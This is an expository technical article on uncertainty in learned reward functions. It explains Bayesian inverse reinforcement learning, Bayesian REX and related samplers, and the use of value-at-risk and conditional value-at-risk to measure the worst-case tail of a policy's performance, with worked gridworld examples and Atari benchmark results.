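# Conditional value-at-risk and high-confidence performance bounds when a learned reward is uncertain

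## Why a reward learned from people stays uncertain

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a risk measure from finance, is the average outcome in the worst share of cases, such as the worst 5%. Machine learning researchers apply it to agents (programs or robots that choose actions) that learn their goals from people's behaviour or judgements instead of a hand-written formula. Such evidence usually fits many different goals, so nobody can be sure how well the agent will serve the person's actual goal. A high-confidence performance bound is a number that the agent's true performance exceeds with a stated probability despite that uncertainty.

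Both ideas build on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to collect as much numerical reward as it can.

### Policies, returns and features

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a reward function $r(s,a)$, which assigns a number to each action in each state. "Markov" means that the past affects the next state only through the present state and action. A policy $\pi$ specifies how likely the agent is to take each action in each state. Its expected return under a reward function $r$ is the total reward it collects on average, with rewards further off counting for less:

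$$\rho(\pi, r) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

At $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward twenty steps away counts for about 36% of its face value.

Someone has to specify the reward $r$, but for many tasks nobody can. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses the example of highway driving. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, a slight preference for the middle lane, and a dislike of changing lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently but did not believe they could write down how much weight each factor should get.

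They could still name the things that matter, and this suggests a simpler form for the reward. Let $\phi(s,a)$ be a list of measurable features (has the car just hit something? is it in the middle lane?) and let $w$ be a list of unknown weights, so that $r(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s,a)$. The weights do not change over time, so they come out of the sum:

$$\rho(\pi, r) = w \cdot \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \phi(s_t,a_t)\Big] = w \cdot \mu(\pi).$$

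The vector $\mu(\pi)$ holds the policy's feature counts, the expected discounted total of each feature along its trajectories. Only $w$ represents what the person values, and $\mu(\pi)$ doesn't depend on it, so an engineer can compute $\mu(\pi)$ once and then score the policy under thousands of candidate weight vectors with one dot product each. The linear form still allows complex rewards, because the features can be complicated nonlinear functions of the state.

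### Demonstrations and preferences as evidence

Engineers who cannot write the weights down can try to infer them. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses demonstrations, which are records of the states a person visited and the actions they took while doing the task. The algorithm searches for a reward function that explains this behaviour as an attempt to earn a high return.

Pairwise preferences are the other common kind of evidence. A person watches two stretches of behaviour and picks the better one. People make mistakes, so the usual model treats the choice as partly random. If $G(\zeta)$ is the discounted reward collected along a trajectory $\zeta$, the probability that the person prefers $\zeta_2$ to $\zeta_1$ is

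$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,[G(\zeta_2) - G(\zeta_1)]}},$$

where $\beta$ sets how reliable the person is. At $\beta = 1$ the person picks the better trajectory 73% of the time when the returns differ by 1, and more than 99% of the time when they differ by 5.

If noise is ignored, each piece of evidence constrains the reward, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) describe in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. An optimal demonstration rules out every reward under which some other policy would have earned more, and a preference rules out every reward under which the rejected trajectory scores higher than the chosen one. The rewards that satisfy all the constraints form what they call the feasible set. More evidence can only shrink this set, but rarely to a single reward.

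### A robot and a red floor

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, illustrate this uncertainty with a small grid of red and white cells. Each colour has an unknown reward, and the exit is in the bottom right corner. The agent sees one demonstration, in which the demonstrator stays on white cells and leaves by the exit. This gives some evidence that red is worse than white and that leaving is good, but it does not show how bad red is. The demonstrator also never went near the top right, where the shortest way out crosses red.

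In an invented example with no discounting, each white cell gives a reward of $-1$ and each red cell gives $-c$, where $c$ is unknown. The demonstrator crossed six white cells and rejected a route over two white and two red cells. The demonstrated route has a return of $-6$ and the rejected one $-2 - 2c$, so if the demonstrator chose well, $c$ is more than 2, but it could be 2.1 or 200.

Now the robot starts in the top right. A shortcut crosses three white cells and one red, for a return of $-3 - c$, and a detour crosses eight white cells, for a return of $-8$. The shortcut is better only if $c$ is below 5. The demonstration doesn't show whether it is, and repeating the same walk a hundred times would not help.

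### Why more data may not settle the reward

The ambiguity in the grid example is general. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Stuart Russell with observing in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, then worked out the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. That set always includes useless rewards. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, every policy is optimal under a reward of zero everywhere, so the zero reward explains any demonstration. A constant reward does the same. Extra constraints can rule out these rewards, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) reports that many others may remain, and its method needs a further rule to choose one.

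Some of the remaining ambiguity in the reward is harmless. Take any function $\Phi$ of the state and add $\Phi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]$ to the reward, where $s'$ is the next state. Along a trajectory the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving only $\Phi(s_0)$, the value at the starting state. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, considers demonstrators who choose actions by a softmax rule, meaning that better actions are exponentially more likely. For them, two rewards produce the same behaviour in a fixed environment exactly when they differ by such a term, so more data from that environment cannot distinguish the two. This does not matter to an agent that only needs a good policy for the same environment, but if the environment changes, the added terms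 may no longer cancel.

The ambiguity in the red-floor example matters because it changes which policy is best. It arises from states the demonstrator never visits. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that even infinitely many trajectories from an optimal demonstrator leave the reward in unvisited states almost unconstrained. The only constraint is that leaving the visited region must not be more attractive than staying in it.

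Preferences can also leave the reward uncertain, because a ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose a person ranks three outcomes without error. Rewards of 3, 1 and 0 fit that ranking, and so do rewards of 1.5, 1 and 0. Now suppose an agent must choose between the middle outcome for certain and an even gamble on the best and the worst. The middle outcome is worth 1 under both sets of rewards, but the gamble is worth 1.5 under the first and 0.75 under the second, so the right choice depends on which set is correct. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) contains a proof based on an example of this type.

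Human errors can help identify a reward. In the model of noisy preferences above, how often a person errs depends on how far apart the two returns are, so the error rates give information about the size of the difference as well as the order. Skalse and colleagues showed that an unlimited supply of such noisy comparisons, over all possible fragments of behaviour, would determine the reward of every transition that can occur. The reward can therefore be identified in principle, but this requires an exact model of human error and enough repeats to measure every error rate. Real data sets are finite and often small.

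Abbeel and Ng showed that an agent can do about as well as a demonstrator without learning what the demonstrator wanted. If a policy's feature counts are within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's in Euclidean distance, then its return is within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's for every weight vector of length at most 1. But this guarantees no more than the demonstrator's own level of performance, and only from starting points like those in the demonstrations. From the top right of the red-floor grid, neither route matches the demonstrator's counts of six white cells and no red, so the guarantee doesn't help the robot choose between them.

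### Uncertainty about the reward and chance in the environment

Since several rewards remain possible, it makes sense to attach probabilities to them. Call each candidate a reward hypothesis. The reward posterior is the probability distribution over reward hypotheses after seeing the evidence; Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning is the family of methods that compute it from demonstrations. For the robot in the top right corner, suppose the posterior has just three hypotheses:

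| Reward hypothesis | Posterior probability | Return of the shortcut | Return of the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red costs 3 | 70% | −6 | −8 |
| Red costs 6 | 25% | −9 | −8 |
| Red costs 20 | 5% | −23 | −8 |

The shortcut now has a distribution of returns, even though every move in this grid has a fixed result. The spread comes from epistemic uncertainty, which here means not knowing the true reward.

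Chance in the environment is a separate source of variation. If the floor were wet and the robot slipped on one step in ten, its total reward would vary from one run to the next even if everyone agreed on the penalty for red. More demonstrations might well narrow down $c$, but they would not stop the slipping. The expected return already averages over the slips before it is compared across reward hypotheses, so a distribution like the one in the table contains only the uncertainty about the reward.

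In *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) reviewed research on risk in reinforcement learning and found that most of it assumes a known reward and guards against random transitions or an imperfect model of them. Even the methods that learn risk attitudes from demonstrations mostly try to copy how a cautious demonstrator handles chance. Javed and colleagues instead asked how an agent should act when it is uncertain about its objective.

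### Mean, most probable and worst-case rewards

Many reward-learning algorithms return one reward from the feasible set and optimize it as though it were true. Lazzati and Metelli object that the choice is arbitrary and that these methods don't estimate how much the resulting policy might lose under the true reward. Someone who keeps track of the other feasible rewards usually turns them into a policy in one of three ways.

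The most natural approach is to optimize the mean reward. Because return is linear in the reward, the policy that is best for the average reward also has the highest return averaged over the posterior. In the table, the average penalty for red is 4.6, so the shortcut has a mean return of −7.6 and beats the detour at −8. The mean gives no special weight to the shortcut's one-in-twenty chance of a −23 return. This may be fine for a robot vacuum cleaner crossing an unfamiliar floor pattern. Brown and colleagues contrast that case with a self-driving car that detects an unknown object on the road, where a small chance of a very bad outcome ought to change the plan.

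The MAP (maximum a posteriori) reward is the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability. Here it gives red a penalty of 3, which again favours the shortcut. Optimizing it discards even more information about the posterior than averaging does. If the probabilities were 60%, 25% and 15%, the mean penalty for red would rise to 6.3, enough to make the detour better on average. The MAP reward would stay the same, so a policy that optimizes it would still go straight across the red.

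Maxmin guards against the worst reward by choosing the policy whose lowest return over all the admissible hypotheses is highest. Here it picks the detour, since −8 is higher than −23. Lazzati and Metelli recommend a version that minimizes the worst-case loss, because it needs only the set of possible rewards, not their probabilities. But maxmin ignores probabilities even when they are available. If the posterior puts 99.99% on a penalty of 3 and 0.01% on a penalty of 20, maxmin still sends the robot on the detour, which almost certainly gives up 2 units of return. Brown and colleagues cite the example of a robot that avoids every new patch of red flooring because it could be lava.

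The mean, the MAP reward and maxmin all lack a way to specify how much of the distribution's lower tail should count. Looking directly at that tail provides one, and it gives engineers two tasks.

An engineer may already have a policy and want to use a quantile to measure how badly it could do. The 5% quantile of a distribution is the value with 5% of the probability below it, which is −9 for the shortcut. If the engineer trusts the posterior, they can say that the shortcut's return is at least −9 with 95% probability. That statement is true, but it leaves out the possible return of −23.

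They may instead still have to choose the policy, and want one that does well in the tail. To find one, Brown and colleagues, and later Javed and colleagues, score a policy partly by its CVaR. At the 5% level, the CVaR is −23 for the shortcut and −8 for the detour.

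## Computing a posterior over reward functions

A reward posterior comes from Bayes' rule. If $D$ is the evidence, then

$$P(r \mid D) \propto P(D \mid r)\,P(r).$$

The prior $P(r)$ is the probability of a reward hypothesis $r$ before we see the evidence $D$. The likelihood $P(D \mid r)$ is the probability that someone with reward $r$ would have produced $D$. Calculating the likelihood requires a model of how people act and, for demonstrations, a lot of computing time.

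### Demonstrations as noisy choices

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced this approach for demonstrations, because a record of behaviour typically fits more than one reward. Their model assumes that the demonstrator is trying to maximize total reward and follows a fixed policy, so the choice in one state does not depend on earlier choices. It compares actions by their optimal value $Q^*_r(s,a)$, the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting optimally under $r$. The demonstrator chooses among these values by the softmax rule, and the probabilities of the $n$ recorded choices $(s_1,a_1),\dots,(s_n,a_n)$ multiply:

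$$P(D \mid r) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{Z_r(s_i)}\,\exp\!\big(\beta\, Q^*_r(s_i,a_i)\big).$$

Here $Z_r(s_i)$ is the sum of the same exponential over every action available in state $s_i$, so that the probabilities there add up to 1.

At $\beta = 0$ the demonstrator acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows they almost always take the best action.

The red-floor example shows what this likelihood can and cannot settle. The demonstrator chose a white route with a return of $-6$ over a route with a return of $-2-2c$, where $c$ is the unknown penalty for red. Suppose $c$ could be 1, 3, 6 or 20, with equal prior probabilities, and treat the route as a single choice with $\beta = 1$:

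| Penalty for red | Prior | Chance of choosing the white route | Posterior after one walk | Posterior after ten identical walks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 12% | 4% | 0% |
| 3 | 25% | 88% | 29% | 12% |
| 6 | 25% | 99.97% | 33% | 44% |
| 20 | 25% | nearly 100% | 33% | 44% |

Repeated walks give some information here, unlike with a demonstrator who never errs. Someone who faced a penalty of 3 would take the red route about one time in eight, so ten walks that all avoid it are evidence against that penalty. But the walks barely distinguish a penalty of 6 from one of 20, because a demonstrator would avoid red almost every time under either. Their relative probability therefore comes almost entirely from the prior. For the robot in the top right corner, the shortcut has a return of $-23$ if the penalty is 20, so the prior largely determines how heavy the lower tail is.

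Ramachandran and Amir suggested a uniform prior within fixed limits for someone who knows nothing about the task, and a Gaussian or Laplace prior centred on zero if most states probably have rewards close to zero. For planning tasks with a few goal states, they proposed a beta distribution with peaks at the low and high ends. They also tested a prior that linked the rewards of neighbouring states, using adventure games in which an agent hunts for treasure in a dungeon. Neighbouring states there can have similar rewards because, for example, whether a door is locked hardly matters once the agent has the treasure. The rewards inferred with this prior were more accurate than those inferred with the uniform and Gaussian priors.

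Ramachandran and Amir also proved that Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm returns the MAP reward under a Laplace prior when the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known. They preferred the posterior mean because these posteriors typically have several peaks, and the highest may not be representative.

### Sampling and its cost

The posterior usually has no closed form. The likelihood is a complicated function of the reward, and converting the product of prior and likelihood into probabilities requires dividing by its total over all possible rewards. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids that division by drawing samples. The algorithm starts from some reward, proposes a nearby one, and computes the ratio of their unnormalized posterior probabilities. If the new reward is more probable, the algorithm moves there. If it is only 30% as probable, the algorithm moves there 30% of the time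 and otherwise stays put. Over a long run, the share of steps it spends in any region approaches that region's posterior probability.

The early part of a run depends on the starting point, so practitioners usually discard it. Successive samples also resemble each other, so a thousand steps may provide only as much information as a few dozen independent draws.

The algorithm must compute a likelihood for every proposed reward $r$, and the likelihood depends on $Q^*_r$, the value of each action if the robot behaves optimally afterwards. Computing $Q^*_r$ means solving the whole decision problem for that reward. Even a small change in the reward can alter the best plan. For example, if the penalty for red rises from 4.9 to 5.1, the robot's best route switches from the shortcut to the detour.

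Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, saves computation by keeping the optimal policy for the current reward. When it proposes a neighbouring reward, it evaluates that policy under the new reward and checks whether any other action would be better. If no other action would be better, the policy is still optimal. Otherwise, PolicyWalk improves it, starting from the old policy, which usually takes only a few steps.

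They proved that for $N$ states and a uniform prior, the chain comes within error $\epsilon$ of the posterior in a number of steps proportional to $N^2 \log(1/\epsilon)$, if the limit on rewards shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. They did not consider this a real restriction, since rescaling rewards leaves the optimal policy unchanged. But if $\beta$ stays fixed, rescaling does change the likelihood. Smaller rewards make the modelled demonstrator more random, so the demonstrations carry less information.

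In simulated problems with 10 to 1,000 states, their method recovered rewards and policies more accurately than Ng and Russell's. They also checked the posterior in a 16-state problem by generating many rewards and keeping those that led to the same demonstration. For two of the states, scatter plots of these rewards and of the posterior samples looked alike.

These problems are much smaller than a video game played from the screen, where solving the decision problem once means training an agent by reinforcement learning. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) estimates that a single posterior sample for an Atari game takes 10 or more hours on a high-end graphics processor. At that rate, 100,000 samples would take more than a century.

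### Bayesian reward extrapolation

Brown and colleagues' alternative, Bayesian reward extrapolation (Bayesian REX), learns instead from preferences between recorded trajectories. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, the model of noisy choices between pairs described in the previous section. To compute the likelihood of those preferences, the algorithm only has to add up the candidate reward along trajectories it already has. It never has to solve the decision problem to find the best behaviour.

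This would still be slow if the reward function were a large neural network, because each proposal would require running the network on every frame of every trajectory. Bayesian REX therefore trains most of the network beforehand and treats only the last layer as uncertain.

For the Atari games, the network's input is a stack of four greyscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels, and its output is a list of 64 numbers, $\phi(s)$, called an embedding. These numbers play the role of the reward features. Since nobody has told the network which features matter, it learns them from the demonstrations through five tasks:

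- predicting which action came between two successive frame stacks, which requires information about what the player controls;
- predicting the next embedding from the current one and the action, repeated over five steps, which requires information about short-term changes;
- estimating how many steps separate two moments of the same demonstration, which tracks long-term progress;
- reconstructing the original frames from the embedding with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it;
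- predicting which of two trajectory snippets came from the better demonstration.

The first four tasks are self-supervised, meaning that the right answers come from the recordings. The fifth uses the preferences. Every task except the autoencoder has only one layer on top of the embedding, which encourages features that are useful in a weighted sum.

Agents trained on rewards learned with only the self-supervised tasks scored under 200 points in Beam Rider and zero in Enduro. Agents did much better when the rewards were learned with only the preference task. Combining all the tasks led to higher scores still in Beam Rider, Enduro and Seaquest, but the preference task alone did better in Space Invaders.

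After pre-training, Bayesian REX freezes the embedding and writes the reward as $r(s) = w\cdot\phi(s)$. It adds up the embeddings along each recorded trajectory $\zeta_i$ once and stores the total, $f_i = \sum_{s\in\zeta_i}\phi(s)$. The likelihood of the preferences $\mathcal{P}$ is then

$$P(\mathcal{P}\mid w) = \prod_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{P}} \frac{e^{\beta\, w\cdot f_j}}{e^{\beta\, w\cdot f_i}+e^{\beta\, w\cdot f_j}},$$

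where $(i,j)$ means that the person preferred trajectory $j$ to trajectory $i$. With 12 trajectories, a new proposal costs 12 dot products of length 64, however long the trajectories are and however large the network is.

Sampling starts from a random weight vector of length 1 and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a new vector from a Gaussian distribution centred on the current one, with a standard deviation of 0.005 (0.05 for Seaquest), and divide it by its length so that the new vector also has length 1.
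2. Compute its prior probability times its likelihood from the stored sums, with $\beta = 1$.
3. Accept it with a probability equal to its ratio to the current vector's value, or always if the ratio exceeds 1.
4. Record the current vector, whether or not it has changed.

In the Atari experiments, Brown and colleagues ran 200,000 steps, dropped the first 5,000 and kept every twentieth after that, which left about 9,750 weight vectors.

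Their prior assigns zero probability to any weight vector that gives the lowest-ranked demonstration a negative return, and equal probability to all others. They explain this clearly, but their formula mistakenly tests whether an exponential is below zero, which never happens. They added the rule to obtain rewards that work well in reinforcement learning, but it is also a real assumption about the reward, because it removes every weight vector on one side of a plane.

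Preferences provide little information about a reward's overall scale, and returns under different hypotheses are hard to compare without a common scale. Fixing the length of the weight vector provides one, but the choice of scale can change which hypothesis looks worst. In the red-floor example, scaling the weights ($-1$ for white and $-c$ for red) to length 1 changes the shortcut's returns from $-6$, $-9$ and $-23$ to about $-1.90$, $-1.48$ and $-1.15$. The hypothesis with the harshest relative penalty for red now gives the shortcut its best return.

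### What the speed-up covers

Brown and colleagues used 66 preference labels to generate 100,000 posterior samples in about 5 minutes on a personal laptop, without its graphics processor. They ranked 12 demonstrations by the true game score, without human judgement, and derived a label for every possible pair, so the labels depend heavily on one another.

The 5 minutes cover only the sampling. Pre-training the embedding required a high-end graphics processor, and turning a sampled reward into a policy still requires ordinary reinforcement learning, which took 50 million frames in these experiments. The method saves time by doing that reinforcement learning once at the end instead of once per proposal. Brown and Niekum (2019) considered reusing policies from one reward to the next to avoid the repeated training in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, an earlier version of the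 work, but rejected the idea because the available methods either might not save any time or gave estimates too loose for accurate likelihood ratios.

Bayesian REX is fast because it holds the embedding fixed. Its posterior therefore contains no uncertainty about the features, and if pre-training misses something the person cares about, no weight vector can add it to the reward.

### Gridworld and Atari results

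On small problems both methods are affordable, which allows a direct comparison. Brown and colleagues generated 100 random 6-by-6 grids with four features and optimized the mean reward of each posterior. They measured the policy loss, which is how much less the resulting policy earned than the best possible one under the true reward:

| Evidence | Method | 2 demos | 5 demos | 10 demos | 20 demos | 30 demos |
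|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrations | Bayesian IRL | 0.045 | 0.034 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| Optimal demonstrations | Bayesian REX | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| Ranked suboptimal demonstrations | Bayesian IRL | 3.512 | 3.319 | 2.791 | 3.078 | 3.158 |
| Ranked suboptimal demonstrations | Bayesian REX | 1.796 | 0.393 | 0.026 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

Bayesian IRL, the older method, performs better than Bayesian REX when every demonstration is optimal. Bayesian REX needs comparisons, so Brown and colleagues added random walks and labelled them as worse than the demonstrations. These comparisons give little information about which of two good routes is better, and the loss stops falling at 0.034. Bayesian IRL also learns from every action the demonstrator could have taken but didn't.

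The suboptimal demonstrations were random walks, ranked by their true return. Bayesian IRL predictably failed on them because it ignores the ranking and, with $\beta$ set to 50 in this experiment, assumes a nearly perfect demonstrator. A variant that learns from examples labelled good or bad did better, but with 20 demonstrations its loss was 0.843 at its best setting, compared with 0.006 for Bayesian REX. Bayesian REX did poorly with two walks because they give only one comparison. With ten or more, it matched Bayesian IRL given the same number of optimal demonstrations.

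For Atari games, Brown and colleagues compared Bayesian REX with two methods that don't produce a posterior. T-REX also learns from ranked demonstrations but returns only the single reward that fits them best. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains an agent to visit the same states and take the same actions as the demonstrator. The scores are averages over 30 games:

| Game | Best demonstration | Bayesian REX, mean reward | Bayesian REX, MAP reward | T-REX | GAIL |
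|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 221 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 587 | 0.3 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 | 370 |

The columns for the mean and MAP rewards follow the paper's main results, but two tables in its appendix give the same numbers with the labels reversed. The labels matter most in Enduro, where one reward led to a score of 488 and the other to 135. In separate evaluations in the appendix, the mean policy scored 497 and the MAP policy 134 in Enduro, and 1,144 and 928 in Space Invaders. These scores support the labels in the main table, although the appendix's discussion of Enduro describes the MAP policy as better.

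Under either labelling, Bayesian REX beat the best demonstration in all five games, though in Seaquest the weaker of its two policies won by only 6 points. It beat T-REX in three games and lost in two, so keeping a whole posterior did not reduce performance much. These scores do not show whether the posterior's uncertainty is accurate, since a method can find a good mean reward and still get the spread around it wrong.

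### Other approximations for neural rewards

Engineers often estimate a neural network's uncertainty with an ensemble or dropout instead of sampling from a posterior. An ensemble consists of several networks trained from different starting points, and the spread of their answers is used to estimate the uncertainty. Dropout switches off random parts of a single network, and the estimate comes from how much its answers vary as different parts are switched off. Brown and colleagues tried both on the same games, with five T-REX networks and with 50 random dropout masks. Dropout reached 7,243 points in Beam Rider, the highest of any method, but only 53 in Breakout. The ensemble was slightly ahead in Space Invaders with 1,165. Both scored zero in Seaquest. They also cite a theoretical objection to dropout. Uncertainty about a fixed reward should shrink towards zero as data accumulate, but the spread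 from dropout does not.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) presents a method that updates the posterior after every new answer using an extended Kalman filter. This algorithm tracks a hidden quantity, such as a vehicle's position, from noisy measurements. Here the hidden quantity is the set of network weights, and each preference label is a measurement. The filter replaces the Bradley–Terry likelihood with a linear approximation and keeps the posterior Gaussian, so each update is a short calculation.

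A Gaussian over all the weights would be too large to store, since a network with a million weights needs a covariance matrix with a trillion entries. Zhou and Biyik therefore train the network briefly on a small initial data set, record how the weights change, and keep only the main directions of change. The filter works with coordinates along those directions. Unlike in Bayesian REX, the weights of every layer can vary, but only together along these directions.

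In reported experiments on two collections of control tasks, one with camera images, the filter matched or beat four other Bayesian deep learning methods in calibration and in the number of questions needed, and it ran much faster. An ensemble has to retrain all its networks on all the data after each answer, whereas the filter processes only the newest answer. The calibration results concern predicted preferences between trajectories, so they do not directly test the lower tail of a policy's return.

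### Sampling action values instead of rewards

None of this helps someone who has only demonstrations. For that case Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the calculation around. Finding optimal action values from a reward requires planning, but finding the reward from the values takes one subtraction:

$$r(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\Big].$$

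The ValueWalk sampler proposes action values, computes the likelihood directly from them, and derives the reward only to find its prior probability. The calculation is also differentiable, so ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC that uses the gradient of the posterior to propose distant but still probable samples.

In a grid of 144 states, PolicyWalk took 246 seconds to produce the equivalent of one independent sample, while ValueWalk took 0.77 seconds. PolicyWalk with the Hamiltonian sampler took 18 seconds, so both changes contributed to the speedup. In a nine-state grid, the posteriors from ValueWalk and PolicyWalk did not differ significantly in statistical tests. ValueWalk is still slow on larger problems, taking 2 to 19 hours on three standard control tasks.

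AVRIL, a method that Chan and van der Schaar published in 2021, needed 1 to 5 minutes on the same tasks. It uses variational inference, which fits a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, to the posterior as closely as possible. But AVRIL keeps only a single estimate of the action values and ties the reward to it, which removes much of the uncertainty. In the nine-state grid, some of its reward distributions were so narrow that they made the true rewards of both the goal and the hazard extremely improbable. ValueWalk's posterior on that grid was wide and lopsided. For example, it gave some probability to a mildly negative reward for the goal, since a demonstrator might head there just to escape something worse. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found AVRIL's uncertainty estimates too unreliable for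 deciding which demonstration to request next. They went back to MCMC and reran it from scratch after each new demonstration.

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) combined the two ideas in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, QVIRL, fits a Gaussian distribution to the action values, including the correlations between them, and derives the reward distribution from it. They tested it with five short demonstrations on each of 100 random 8-by-8 grids, which were small enough for ValueWalk to supply reference samples. A well-calibrated 90% interval should contain the true reward of a state about 90% of the time. ValueWalk's intervals contained it 89% of the time, QVIRL's 90% and AVRIL's only 52%. QVIRL also runs on Atari games directly from pixels, and it scored about as well there as a strong method without a posterior (19.7 against 20.0 in Pong, and 701 against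 740 in Space Invaders). No reference posterior exists for those games, so the calibration result covers only the grids.

Bajgar and colleagues also compared the tails by looking for policies with a high CVaR at the 10% level. On a scale where a random policy's true return is 0 and the best possible one is 100, the policy optimized for CVaR with ValueWalk's samples reached a CVaR of 62, and the one optimized with QVIRL's approximation reached 50. Both values were computed under the ValueWalk posterior. Compared with optimizing the mean reward under QVIRL, optimizing the CVaR raised the policy's CVaR by less than one point, well within the statistical error, and lowered its average return over the posterior from 106 to 90. Bajgar and colleagues take this as a sign that QVIRL approximates the tail less accurately than the mean. Accurate intervals for individual states don't guarantee an accurate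 tail for a whole policy, because a policy's return adds up rewards from many states and depends on how the errors in them are correlated.

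## Measuring the lower tail of performance

Given samples from a reward posterior, an engineer can compute a policy's expected return under each sampled reward hypothesis. The result is a list of numbers, and the lower tail is the bad end of that list. Suppose there are ten equally likely hypotheses and two policies to choose from:

| Hypothesis | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
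| Return of policy A | −15 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Return of policy B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Policy A does better under nine of the ten hypotheses and has the higher mean, 6 versus 5. Whether it is the better choice depends on how much weight the −15 should get.

### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

Value-at-risk (VaR) is the performance at the edge of the tail. If $X$ is the policy's return under a hypothesis drawn from the posterior, and $1-\alpha$ is the tail fraction, then

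$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha[X] = \sup\{x : P(X \ge x) \ge \alpha\}.$$

Value-at-risk (VaR) is the highest number that the return reaches or exceeds with probability at least $\alpha$. At a 20% tail fraction, $\alpha$ is 0.8. Policy A earns at least 7 under eight of the ten hypotheses, so its VaR is 7. Policy B's VaR is 5.

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average return within the tail. The worst 20% of policy A's returns are −15 and 6, so its CVaR is −4.5. Policy B's is still 5, so B is better by CVaR even though A is better by the mean and by VaR. If A's worst return were −150 instead of −15, its VaR would still be 7, but its CVaR would fall to −72.

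CVaR averages over exactly the tail fraction, even if this means counting only part of a hypothesis. At a 25% tail fraction, the tail of policy A holds two and a half hypotheses, and its CVaR is $(-15 + 6 + 0.5 \times 7)/2.5 = -2.2$. CVaR is also commonly defined as the average of all outcomes at or below the VaR, which is correct for continuous distributions but not for a list of samples. Three of A's returns are at or below its VaR of 7, and their average is about −0.67, but they make up 30% of the probability. *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) gives similar examples with financial losses.

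### A formula that works for samples

Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a way to calculate CVaR without first finding the VaR. For returns, their formula is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X] = \max_{\sigma}\left(\sigma - \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\sigma - X)_+\big]\right),$$

where $(\sigma - X)_+$ is the shortfall below a trial threshold $\sigma$, or zero if there is no shortfall.

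Raising $\sigma$ by a small amount increases the first term by that amount. It also increases the shortfall under every hypothesis whose return is already below $\sigma$. The expression therefore has slope $1 - P(X<\sigma)/(1-\alpha)$. It rises while less than the tail fraction lies below $\sigma$ and falls once more than the tail fraction does, so it peaks at the edge of the tail. For policy A at a 20% tail fraction, the values are:

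| Threshold σ | −15 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the expression | −15 | −4.5 | −4.5 | −5 | −7 | −10 |

The maximum is −4.5, which is the CVaR. To see why this also works when the tail includes part of a hypothesis, write the probabilities as $p_i$ and the returns as $x_i$, and rearrange the expression:

$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\left[\sum_{x_i<\sigma} p_i x_i + \sigma\,\big(1-\alpha-P(X<\sigma)\big)\right].$$

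The sum covers the returns below $\sigma$, and the other term fills the rest of the tail with returns of exactly $\sigma$. At a 25% tail fraction and $\sigma = 7$, that term adds the missing half of the third hypothesis, and the formula gives −2.2, as before.

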